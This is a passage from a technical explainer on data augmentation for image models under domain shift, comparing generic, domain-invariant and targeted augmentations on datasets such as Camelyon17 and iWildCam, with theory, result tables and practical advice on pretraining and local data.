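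$$x_{\text{d:robust}} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_{\text{robust}}, \sigma^2 I), \qquad x_{\text{d:spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_{\text{spu}}, \sigma^2 I).$$

The label depends on the object features and the robust traits, plus random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$y = \beta_{\text{obj}}^\top x_{\text{obj}} + \beta_{\text{robust}}^\top \mu_{\text{robust}} + \varepsilon.$$

The ratio $\gamma^2 = \tau^2/\sigma^2$ measures how much domains differ from one another relative to how much images within a domain differ. There are $p_{\text{robust}}$ robust dimensions, and $p_{\text{dom}}$ is the total number of robust and spurious dimensions.

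The theorems assume unlimited images from $D$ training domains. They concern the *excess error*, which is the expected squared error in new domains minus that of the best possible linear model. All three contain the same quantity:

$$E_0 = \frac{\tau^2\gamma^2\lVert\beta_{\text{robust}}\rVert^2}{1+\gamma^2}.$$

**Theorem 1** covers unaugmented training. If $D < p_{\text{dom}}$, the excess error is at least

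$$E_0\left(1 - \frac{D}{p_{\text{dom}}}\right).$$

The training domains are $D$ points in a $p_{\text{dom}}$-dimensional space. The model can learn how the label changes only along the directions these points span. On average, a fraction $D/p_{\text{dom}}$ of the squared length of $\beta_{\text{robust}}$ lies within the span, and the model misses the rest. The directions it learns also mix robust and spurious traits, so the model gives weight to both.

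With unlimited images, the regression learns to ignore the noise features even without augmentation. Generic augmentation only randomizes those features, so it produces the same model and has the same lower bound.

With domain-invariant augmentation, the excess error is exactly $E_0$ however many domains there are, because the model has lost all information about the robust traits (Theorem 4).

**Theorem 2** covers targeted augmentation. It requires $\gamma^2 > 1$ and, for some $r$ between 0 and 1, more than $2(p_{\text{robust}}+2)\log(4Dp_{\text{robust}})/(1-r)^2$ domains. The excess error is then at most

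$$E_0\left(\frac{1}{D} + \frac{2(p_{\text{robust}}+2)\log(4Dp_{\text{robust}})}{D(1+\gamma^2 r)^2}\right).$$

The number of spurious dimensions doesn't appear in this bound. The model has to learn only the robust dimensions, and its excess error falls roughly in proportion to $\log D / D$.

### A case with 200 domains

Suppose there are 5 robust and 500 spurious dimensions, with $\tau^2 = 1$, $\gamma^2 = 10$ and $\lVert\beta_{\text{robust}}\rVert^2 = 1$. Then $E_0 = 10/11$, or 0.91. With 200 training domains, Theorem 1 gives $0.91 \times (1 - 200/505)$, or 0.55. Theorem 2 with $r = 0.2$ requires more than 181 domains, so it applies here and gives a bound of $0.91 \times (0.005 + 0.065)$, or 0.06.

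| Training | Excess error, 200 domains | Excess error, 400 domains |
|---|---|---|
| Unaugmented or generic | At least 0.55 | At least 0.19 |
| Domain-invariant | Exactly 0.91 | Exactly 0.91 |
| Targeted | At most 0.06 | At most 0.01 |

For comparison, even the best linear model has an error of 0.09 because of noise in the robust features. Without augmentation, training would need at least 470 domains to match the guarantee that targeted augmentation has with 200. Of the squared weight that the unaugmented model gives to domain-dependent features, only about 40% is on robust ones. The bound of 0.06 is very conservative, since typical values in the exact formula behind it give an excess error below 0.001.

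### Simulations with limited images

Real training sets are finite, so Gao and colleagues ran simulations with the same dimensions plus 500 noise dimensions. They used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, and tested each model on 1,000 new domains. With 100,000 training examples across all domains, the results matched the theorems. Generic augmentation did no better than unaugmented training, and targeted augmentation did far better than both.

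With 5,000 examples, generic augmentation reduced the error in new domains. A regression trained on so few examples can use their noise features to memorize them, and randomizing those features prevents this. But the error with generic augmentation fell only slowly as domains were added, and targeted augmentation had a much lower error when there were fewer than 1,000 domains. Domain-invariant augmentation had a lower error than generic or no augmentation when there were few domains, but a higher error when there were many.

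Gao and colleagues use the smaller simulation to explain why some generic augmentations helped on real images. The explanation could hold even for a training set as large as iWildCam's, because a large network can memorize it. But it's hard to tell in advance which datasets count as small. The explanation also implies that generic augmentation should help more with fewer training images, whereas Wiles and colleagues found that RandAugment did poorly when they shrank their training sets.

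The results for domain-invariant training fit the theory somewhat better. CDAN and IRM scored below unaugmented training on iWildCam's new cameras, as the theory predicts if habitat matters. LISA gained 8 points on Camelyon17, which has only three training hospitals. This fits the smaller simulation, where domain invariance helped when there were few domains.

### Limits of the theory

The theory's models are linear and take the four kinds of feature as separate inputs. In a photograph, every pixel mixes the four kinds, and no operation randomizes exactly one. The theory predicts only the effect of randomizing certain features, so a developer still has to work out which features a rotation or a change of hue affects.

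The theory also assumes that new domains come from the same distribution as the training domains. iWildCam meets this assumption better than Camelyon17 because its cameras were assigned to the training and test sets at random, while Camelyon17's test hospital was chosen for being unusual. A scanner type that none of the training hospitals owned, or a country with larger cars, could lie outside the distribution. A wide range of training domains would then guarantee little, and even a robust feature might stop predicting the label.

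### High and low frequencies

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) attributes the gains and losses from augmentation to the image frequencies that a model relies on. Any image is a sum of waves of brightness. Low-frequency waves change gradually across the picture, as a clear sky does, and high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next, as fine texture does. Natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies. Random noise spreads its energy evenly across all frequencies, so it disturbs the high ones far more relative to the energy the image has there.

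Yin and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. They compared ordinary training, training with added Gaussian noise, and training with AutoAugment. They tested each network on photographs corrupted at five strengths. The table gives some of the average accuracies.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
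| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 76.2 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.7 | 92.3 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 94.6 |
| Low contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 95.3 |

Training with noise gained 25 points on shot noise but lost 18 on fog and 25 on low contrast. Yin and colleagues explain that training with noise makes a network ignore high frequencies and rely on low ones. Fog and loss of contrast mostly change the low frequencies. Loss of contrast does so because it shrinks all frequencies in proportion, and the low ones are the strongest.

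To test this, they trained a network with a filter that removes high frequencies from its input. It also did better than ordinary training on shot noise (74.5%) and worse on fog (81.9%) and low contrast (69.2%). This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the filter forces the network to use low frequencies even though it never trained on noise.

The same reasoning fits the MRI result, where adding noise to the training images didn't help on other makers' scanners. A difference in brightness between two large areas of tissue is mainly a low-frequency change. *D-GAP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a network's sensitivity to each frequency to decide how strongly to alter that frequency.

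However, frequency alone doesn't predict which augmentation will help. Yin and colleagues made "fog noise", random noise that matches the strength of fog at each frequency. Training on it lowered accuracy on the heaviest fog from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can do without high frequencies but not low ones, which carry most of a natural image. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) similarly attributes the harm to the loss of the image's natural statistics.

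The trade-off isn't inevitable, since AutoAugment improved accuracy on nearly every corruption. In *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022), adding single waves to AugMix's training images reduced errors across all frequency ranges. The test disturbances were also single waves, so the gain may partly come from training on the same kind of disturbance.

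### Similarity to the test images

*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) proposes that an augmentation helps when some of its altered images resemble the test images. In one experiment, shifting and rotating the training pictures helped on motion-blurred test images, but changing the training pictures' colours did not. Although no training picture was blurred, the augmentation overlaid shifted copies of each picture, which looks much like a blur.

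To measure resemblance, they represent an alteration $t$ by how far it moves a network's features $\hat{f}$ on average:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat{f}(t(x)) - \hat{f}(x)\big].$$

The *minimal sample distance* between an augmentation and a corruption is the distance from the corruption's average to the nearest of many sampled alterations $a$:

$$d = \min_a \big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \big\rVert.$$

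An augmentation's closeness to a shift can be judged by its nearest alteration, because a few good examples are enough. Models trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise made few errors on impulse noise unless almost none of the mixture was impulse noise.

Mintun and colleagues trained a network with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine basic image operations. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between the network's error and the distance from the corruption to the nearest training alteration was above 0.6. Part of this could come from variety alone, since adding operations can only bring the nearest alteration closer. But the benefit also depended on the corruption. Solarizing, which inverts bright pixels, brought the training images closer to impulse noise but not to motion blur.

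They then built ten new corruptions that were unlike the standard ones but about as hard for a normally trained network. The table shows how many percentage points each augmentation cut the error rate by on ImageNet photographs.

| Training | Gain on standard corruptions | Gain on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Style transfer | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
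| Patches of Gaussian noise | 8.8 | 1.1 |

AugMix and noise patches perform equally well on the standard test, but noise patches lose most of their gain on the new one. Broader augmentations are more likely to include something close to an unfamiliar corruption. A buyer should therefore give less weight to a vendor's robustness score if the test corruptions resemble the training augmentations.

The distance measure does not explain every result. It predicted errors poorly for changes in brightness and for AutoAugment on fog. Style transfer also lost much of its gain on the new corruptions, although its images resemble neither set of corruptions.

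A network can lose accuracy even on the distortions used in its training. In *Untapped Potential of Data Augmentation*, Piratla and Shankar (2020) tested AugMix networks on such distortions. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.6% on clean images, 88.9% on images distorted without AugMix's usual blending, and 87.0% when the distortions were also stronger than in training. These losses are modest, and the results include no network trained without AugMix for comparison, so AugMix may still have helped.

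All of this evidence comes from artificial corruptions. The segmentation network trained on simulated fog did slightly worse in real fog than one trained on clear images, although simulated and real fog look alike to a person. The two may be less similar in the network's features, but nobody has reported the minimal sample distance for that case, so the failure neither supports nor refutes the idea.

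The driving experiments with style transfer are harder to explain. Styles taken from paintings worked better than styles taken from the real test streets, even though the street styles should have produced the training images most similar to the test images.

### Damage to the features that carry the label

An augmentation can also destroy the evidence for the label. Gao and colleagues suggest that MixUp and CutMix may have done this on Camelyon17 by mixing the shapes of cells. For example, blending two healthy patches produces one patch with both sets of nuclei. The new patch is still labelled "no tumour", but it can look twice as crowded as healthy tissue, and crowding is one sign of a tumour.

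MixUp would not cause this harm in a linear model, because the label changes in proportion to the features. But averaging the pixels of two images does not average the shape and crowding of their cells.

Recolouring carries a similar risk. The overall shade of a slide is spurious, but the contrast between purple nuclei and pink surroundings shows where the nuclei are. Removing colour from a patch weakens both, which could explain why Wiles and colleagues found that colour changes hurt performance on Camelyon17. Gao and colleagues warn that domain-invariant augmentations, which aim to make images from different hospitals look the same, can also distort cell shape.

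Damage to object features should lower the score in every domain, because those features predict the label in all of them. Suppose an augmentation in the linear model replaces the object features with random ones in a fraction $q$ of the training copies, without changing the labels. The learned weights shrink from $\beta_{\text{obj}}$ to $(1-q)\beta_{\text{obj}}$, which adds $q^2\lVert\beta_{\text{obj}}\rVert^2$ to the squared error in every domain. This added error is 1% of $\lVert\beta_{\text{obj}}\rVert^2$ when a tenth of the copies are damaged and 25% when half are.

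On iWildCam, MixUp and CutMix lowered macro F1 by about a point at familiar cameras and slightly more at new ones, which fits the explanation above. The explanation does not fit a result from Gao and colleagues, who trained an image network to recognise birds from spectrograms (pictures of sound). SpecAugment, which blanks out strips of the spectrogram, raised macro F1 from 70.0 to 71.4 at familiar microphones but lowered it from 27.8 to 22.8 at new ones.

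Damage to robust domain-dependent features could produce that pattern. If the blanked strips often hide the insect calls that reveal a habitat, the network may rely more on each microphone's hum, which helps only with microphones seen in training. Nobody has tested this guess or measured how much MixUp or recolouring distorts cell shape, so this explanation has less direct evidence than the other three.

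### Results that none of the explanations predicts

| Known result | Few domains | Frequency | Similarity | Damaged features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise doesn't help on other makers' MRI scanners | Fits | Fits | Fits | No prediction |
| No augmentation helps much on French shopfronts | Fits | No prediction | Fits | No prediction |
| MixUp and CutMix do worse at iWildCam's new cameras | Doesn't fit | No prediction | No prediction | Fits |
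| Colour changes hurt on Camelyon17 | Doesn't fit | No prediction | Doesn't fit | Fits |
| Paintings work better than styles from the test streets | No prediction | No prediction | Doesn't fit | No prediction |
| RandAugment gains on iWildCam and loses on TerraIncognita | Not predicted | Not predicted | Not predicted | Not predicted |

Several of these explanations could apply to the same model, which makes it easy to pick one that fits a result after the fact. RandAugment's 10-point gain on Camelyon17 could come from imitating new stains or from preventing memorization. If RandAugment had instead caused a 10-point drop, damage to the nuclei would have explained it equally well.

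These explanations fail most clearly for RandAugment, which raised the score on one camera-trap dataset and lowered it on the other. In the linear theory, generic augmentation can be useless but not harmful. Similarity between the augmentation and the shift doesn't explain why the effect changed direction, and damaged features should have lowered both scores. The explanations also don't fit well with MixUp's uncertain gain at the new Camelyon17 hospital.

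None of the four explanations takes into account what a network has already learned, although pretraining and mild augmentation seem to reduce how much further augmentation helps.

A direct test would be to train the same pretrained network separately on photographs from 3 and from 243 of iWildCam's cameras, keeping the total number of photographs the same and adding RandAugment's operations one at a time. If RandAugment hurt only with three cameras, the number of domains would matter in a way the linear theory does not account for. If it helped in both cases, the conflicting results would more likely come from the mild augmentation already in the TerraIncognita baseline, or from differences in the animals and places.

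## Choosing an augmentation for a known shift

Sometimes a developer knows what will differ at the next site. A laboratory can see that a new hospital's slides are pinker, and a security company knows which cameras its customer owns. The developer can then design a targeted augmentation in four steps:

1. Name the features that vary between domains.
2. Decide which of them still help prediction in a new domain.
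3. Randomize only the others.
4. Test the result on a held-out domain, against a well-pretrained model that doesn't use the augmentation.

*Semantic Data Augmentation Enhanced Invariant Risk Minimization for Medical Image Domain Generalization* (2025) describes a method that alters images of diabetic retinopathy in the ways the training domains differ, rather than at random. But if one hospital has sicker patients, the domains also differ in disease severity, so the method may alter signs of severity that the model needs.

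The second step therefore takes knowledge of the subject. *Learning Semantic Directions for Feature Augmentation in Domain-Generalized Medical Segmentation* (2025) warns that altering a network's features without such guidance can disrupt the boundaries of lesions. These are plausible choices for four shifts:

| Change at the new site | Randomize | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| Another staining laboratory | Amount of each dye | Shape and crowding of nuclei |
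| Another make of MRI scanner | Relative brightness of tissues, gradual shading | Anatomy, edges of lesions |
| Another camera trap | Individual trees and rocks | Habitat |
| Another security camera, for re-identification | Background, slight overall tint | Differences in the colour of people's clothes |

For the third step, *Connect Later* (Qu and Xie, 2024) recommends matching the range of variation to unlabelled images from the new site. A hospital could estimate the amounts of dye on a few dozen of its own slides and make sure the augmented images cover those amounts.

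If the difference between training and deployment images is known exactly, correcting it may be better than randomizing it. For example, training a network on random focal lengths would pair nearly identical pictures of a car with different correct distances. Rescaling every image to one focal length avoids that.

### Stain colour at a new hospital

In Camelyon17, the tumour patches and healthy patches from the training hospitals differ in average colour, so a network can partly separate them with a simple colour threshold. Gao and colleagues countered this with Stain Color Jitter, a method from earlier pathology research. It estimates how much of each dye a pixel contains, changes the amounts at random and recalculates the colour:

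$$S = -\log(x+\epsilon)\,M^{-1}, \qquad x' = \exp[-(\alpha S + \beta)M] - \epsilon.$$

$x$ holds the pixel's red, green and blue values, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents a logarithm of zero. The fixed matrix $M$ describes how strongly each dye absorbs each colour. The logarithm undoes the exponential in the staining formula, and $M^{-1}$ converts the result into amounts of haematoxylin, eosin and a third dye, DAB, which these slides don't use. The method draws $\alpha$ between $1-\sigma$ and $1+\sigma$, and $\beta$ between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$. Gao and colleagues tried $\sigma$ from 0.05 to 0.1, so the changes are small.

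The nuclei keep their shapes and positions because the method recolours pixels without moving or blending them. An ordinary hue change also preserves shapes, but it can produce colours that no laboratory's stain would. This may be why Wiles and colleagues found that colour changes hurt performance on the same dataset.

Accuracy at the new hospital rose from 65.2% to 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for RandAugment. In-domain accuracy rose from 89.3% to 96.7%, so the performance drop shrank from 24.1 to 6.2 points. Some of the in-domain gain may come from model selection, because Gao and colleagues chose models by their accuracy at the fourth hospital. In the WILDS experiments, choosing models this way lowered the in-domain accuracy of ordinary training.

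The method doesn't imitate a scanner's sharpness, resolution or compression. A laboratory with a new scanner may need to vary those as well.

### Animals on new backgrounds

For iWildCam, Gao and colleagues used an augmentation called Copy-Paste, which cuts the animal out of a training photograph and pastes it onto one of the training set's 48,021 empty frames. Existing software found and traced the animals, so nobody had to outline them by hand.

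The main version uses only backgrounds from cameras that have also recorded the same species. The trees behind the animal change, but the habitat stays roughly the same. Gao and colleagues compared this rule with two others, using macro F1:

| Backgrounds | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 46.5 | 30.2 |
| Any training camera | 47.1 | 34.7 |
| Cameras that recorded the species | 50.2 | 36.5 |
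| Cameras in the same country | 49.3 | 36.7 |

Pasting onto any background accounts for 4.5 of the 6.3 points gained at new cameras, and keeping the habitat adds the other 1.8. A developer who can't identify the habitats would therefore still get most of the benefit. The rule based on species did as well as the one based on countries, which suggests that it preserves roughly the same information without a map.

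Keeping the habitat the same mattered more for bird recordings, probably because the three regions share few species. Pasting calls onto recordings from any region raised macro F1 at new microphones from 27.8 to 33.7, and pasting them only onto recordings from the same region raised it to 37.8.

Unlike RandAugment, Copy-Paste also added effective robustness on iWildCam. Under the species rule, however, if only one camera has recorded a species, every copy of that animal still has that camera's background, which the network can keep using as a shortcut.

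### Adding pretraining

Gao and colleagues trained their Camelyon17 network from random weights. Qu and Xie examined what the same augmentations add after contrastive pretraining. In this pretraining, a network learns without labels to give similar embeddings to altered copies of one image and different embeddings to different images. Developers then train the network on the labelled images as usual.

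Qu and Xie also included an astronomical task, classifying objects by how their brightness changes. Most labelled objects are nearby and most unlabelled ones are distant, so the augmentation recalculates each object's measurements as if it were further away. The table gives out-of-domain scores.

| Training | Camelyon17, accuracy | iWildCam, macro F1 | Astronomy, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 65.2 | 30.4 | 61.3 |
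| Targeted augmentation | 90.5 | 36.1 | 67.5 |
| Pretraining | 91.4 | 31.2 | 67.8 |
| Both | 94.9 | 36.9 | 79.9 |

Pretraining can reduce an augmentation's benefit, leave it unchanged or increase it. On Camelyon17, Stain Color Jitter adds 25.3 points without pretraining but only 3.5 with it. On iWildCam, Copy-Paste adds 5.7 points either way. In astronomy, the augmentation adds about 6 points without pretraining and about 12 with it.

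Qu and Xie explain the difference between the two image datasets by how easily a classifier confuses altered images. In their theory, pretraining helps if images that differ only in class, or only in domain, are easier to confuse than images that differ in both. Camelyon17 meets this condition. iWildCam does not, because the classifier confused different species more often at different cameras (7.6%) than at the same camera (7.1%). The gap is small, and each figure averages only 15 pairs of groups.

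A simpler explanation is that the networks were pretrained on different kinds of images. The Camelyon17 network was pretrained on unlabelled slides from an extended version of the benchmark. These probably included slides from the test hospital, since Qu and Xie designed their method for developers who have unlabelled images from the new site. The iWildCam network was pretrained on ImageNet's everyday photographs.

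The iWildCam baseline may also have been pretrained. Qu and Xie describe their baselines as starting from random weights, but the score of 30.4 is almost the same as the 30.2 that Gao and colleagues got with a network pretrained on ImageNet. If Qu and Xie's baseline also started from ImageNet weights, the 0.8-point gain is a difference between two kinds of pretraining and is little evidence of the value of pretraining itself.

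### Mixing frequencies with D-GAP

Designing an augmentation by hand takes time and expertise. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues developed D-GAP, which uses the network's sensitivity to determine how to alter each image. It takes a training image $x_1$ and an image $x_2$ from another domain and makes a new version of $x_1$ in five steps.

First, a Fourier transform splits the image into waves and gives each wave's *amplitude* $A$ (its strength) and *phase* $P$ (which determines where its peaks fall). The amplitudes contain much of the image's overall colour and contrast, and the phases most of its layout.

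Second, D-GAP calculates how much the classification loss $\mathcal{L}$ would change if the amplitude at each frequency $(u,v)$ changed slightly:

$$G(u,v) = \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_1(u,v)}\right|.$$

Third, it converts this sensitivity map into mixing proportions $D$ between 0 and 1. It subtracts the mean of $G$, divides by the standard deviation, applies an S-shaped function and cuts off extreme values. A frequency with average sensitivity gets a proportion of 0.5, and one that is a standard deviation more sensitive gets 0.73.

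Fourth, it mixes the amplitudes within a central square of the frequency map and combines them with the phases of $x_1$:

$$A_{\text{mix}} = (1-D)A_1 + D A_2.$$

If a wave has an amplitude of 10 in the first image and 20 in the second, a proportion of 0.73 gives a mixed amplitude of 17.3. The inverse Fourier transform then produces an image $\hat{x}_f$ with the layout of $x_1$ and some of the look of $x_2$.

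Fifth, because the result can be blurred or contain artefacts, D-GAP blends in pixels from both original images:

$$\hat{x} = (1-\lambda_2)\hat{x}_f + \lambda_2\big[(1-\lambda_1)x_1 + \lambda_1x_2\big].$$

With both $\lambda$ values at 0.4, the final image is 60% $\hat{x}_f$, 24% $x_1$ and 16% $x_2$.

Wang and colleagues tested the parts separately. One of their datasets, Galaxy10, contains photographs of galaxies from two sky surveys. All networks in the table were pretrained, and the scores are for out-of-domain data.

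| Version | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | Bird recordings | Galaxy10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 31.2 | 91.4 | 30.1 | 54.3 |
| Pixel blending only | 29.1 | 69.8 | 32.4 | 68.2 |
| Frequency mixing only | 35.6 | 95.7 | 37.6 | 77.9 |
| Fixed low-frequency mask instead of sensitivity map | 36.0 | 96.1 | 38.4 | 80.5 |
| Full method | 36.8 | 96.4 | 40.7 | 83.4 |

Pixel blending alone cut accuracy on Camelyon17 by 21.6 points, probably because a healthy patch can pick up faint tumour cells from the second image blended into it. The full method combines blending with frequency mixing and uses fewer pixels from the second image. In this setup, blending raises accuracy by 0.7 points over frequency mixing alone.

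The sensitivity map adds 0.3 points over a fixed low-frequency mask on Camelyon17 and 0.8 on iWildCam, and its benefit is clearer on the other two datasets. The strength of the lowest frequency is the average of each colour across the image, so mixing low frequencies already changes the overall stain.

High sensitivity shows that a network uses a frequency, but not that the frequency is misleading. Wang and colleagues checked whether the most sensitive frequencies depend on the domain. On Galaxy10, the most sensitive tenth of frequencies overlapped by 55.5% between different classes from the same domain and by 54.5% between the same class from different domains. The difference is in the expected direction but too small to show that high sensitivity identifies spurious features. D-GAP therefore doesn't carry out the second step of the procedure, and a developer should check that it preserves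 features such as habitat or disease stage.

D-GAP is meant for cases where unlabelled images from the new site are available, but it doesn't always use them for mixing. For Camelyon17, iWildCam and the bird recordings, the second image came from another training domain. For Galaxy10, it came from the unlabelled test set, so that result isn't directly comparable with those of methods that use no test images. Galaxy10 also showed the largest gain over the best generic method, at 9.3 points.

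At the new hospital, D-GAP scored 96.4%, against 94.9% for Stain Color Jitter on a similarly pretrained network. On iWildCam, D-GAP scored 36.8 and Copy-Paste with pretraining scored 36.9. D-GAP seems to be a reasonable option when nobody can design a specific augmentation, although each training step took 3.7 times as long as in ordinary training.

### Three baselines for one hospital

Without augmentation, networks score 65.2%, 91.4% or 96.0% on Camelyon17, depending on their pretraining. The highest score is from CLIP, which Gao and colleagues fine-tuned on the labelled patches.

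| Network and source | Pretraining images | No augmentation | With augmentation | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, Gao and colleagues | None | 65.2 | 90.5 (Stain Color Jitter) | 73% |
| DenseNet-121, Qu and Xie | Unlabelled tissue slides | 91.4 | 94.9 (Stain Color Jitter) | 41% |
| DenseNet-121, Wang and colleagues | Unlabelled tissue slides | 91.4 | 96.4 (D-GAP) | 58% |
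| CLIP ViT-L/14, Gao and colleagues | Captioned internet pictures | 96.0 | 97.1 (Stain Color Jitter) | 28% |

The share of errors that Stain Color Jitter removes falls from 73% without pretraining to 28% with it, so pretraining must already provide some of the same benefit. This share is a better measure here than the gain in points, which has to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. Comparing D-GAP's 96.4% with RandAugment's 75.3% would credit D-GAP with the effect of pretraining, because RandAugment's score came from a network without pretraining.

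On iWildCam, Copy-Paste raised CLIP's macro F1 at new cameras from 43.5 to 45.5. Qu and Xie found a similar rise, from 42.8 to 44.2, but their 95% intervals overlap. CLIP without Copy-Paste scored 7 points higher than the smaller network with Copy-Paste. Network size alone doesn't explain this gap, since the same large architecture scored only 7.8 when Qu and Xie trained it from random weights.

Trying a better pretrained network may therefore help a developer more than designing an augmentation, and it usually takes less work. If a vendor reports a large gain from augmentation, a buyer should ask how well the same pretrained network does without it.

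### Scanner augmentations in 2025 and 2026

*Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) reports that embeddings from large pathology models tended to group slides by scanner instead of by specimen. Training an extra layer to reduce differences between scanners made the embeddings more consistent and raised the AUC on a task involving EGFR, a cancer gene. Models pretrained on many slides can therefore still benefit from work on a specific shift.

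For MRI, *Contrastive Anatomy-Contrast Disentanglement* (2025) combines several changes meant to cover scanner variation while preserving anatomy. One raises the image's brightness values to a random power, another adds gradual shading, and a third, called GIN, passes the image through random filters that change the contrast between tissues. The method then blends the result with the original image in a random proportion. GIN matters because, in the tests across scanner makers, ordinary rescaling couldn't correct differences in tissue contrast.

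Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, tested GIN on segmentation, starting from a baseline that already had extensive augmentation. GIN+IPA adds spatial mixing to the random filters. MaskGen, their own method, gives the network both the image and a set of features that stay roughly the same across scanners. It randomly hides some of these inputs during training so that the network learns to use both. The table gives average Dice scores.

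| Shift | Baseline | GIN | GIN+IPA | MaskGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate MRI, new sites | 83.0 | 82.1 | 84.1 | 84.7 |
| Brain tumours, new type of MRI scan | 38.9 | 29.9 | 44.7 | 46.2 |
| Abdominal MRI, new imaging phase | 25.3 | 41.1 | 50.3 | 46.0 |
| Abdominal organs, from CT to MRI | 57.4 | 65.1 | 66.5 | 67.5 |

GIN alone gained 16 points when the imaging phase changed but lost 9 when the type of brain scan changed, so even an augmentation designed for medical scans needs testing on each shift. On the prostate test, which is closest to an ordinary move to a new hospital, the best method gained only 1.7 points over the baseline. The widely used nnU-Net, with its default design and augmentation, scored 71.6 on the same test. The baseline already had most of the best method's advantage over nnU-Net, though the baseline and nnU-Net also differ in architecture.

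On the prostate validation scans, a network using only the stable features scored 83.7, while one that also used the image scored up to 87.2. This agrees with the theory that discarding everything that varies between domains loses useful information.

Older targeted augmentations for driving and re-identification include resizing the cars and restyling the pictures of pedestrians, with gains that varied widely between tests.

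### When to collect local data

Gao and colleagues' bird recordings allow a rough comparison between augmentation and local data. To check that shift caused the performance drop, they trained one network on 365 clips from the new microphones and another on clips from the original microphones, which have a training set of 2,089 clips. On other clips from the new microphones, the local network had a macro F1 of 51.9 and the other network had 23.9. This 28-point gap is larger than the 10 points gained by the best augmentation, though that gain was measured on the full test set. The local network scored only 4.1 at the original microphones, so a developer who needs one model for every site should train on both sets.

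Local data is also the better choice when altering the old images can't produce what is new. Recolouring won't turn an American shopfront into a French one, and pasting won't add a species that none of the training cameras recorded. Augmentation can't teach a model a different grading scale either, because it keeps the old labels.

Using a small local sample can recover much of the lost performance, as it did for the lidar detectors and the retinal system. If labels are expensive, a hospital can start with unlabelled images. On Camelyon17, pretraining on unlabelled slides did about as well as Stain Color Jitter, and combining the two did better than either alone.

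Augmentation makes more sense for a vendor that sells to hundreds of hospitals and can't retrain its model for each one, or for a site that has no images yet because its cameras aren't installed. The site will still need some labelled images later to measure the model's performance and set its threshold. Those images should stay out of training. If two cameras or scanners differ, they should include images from both.
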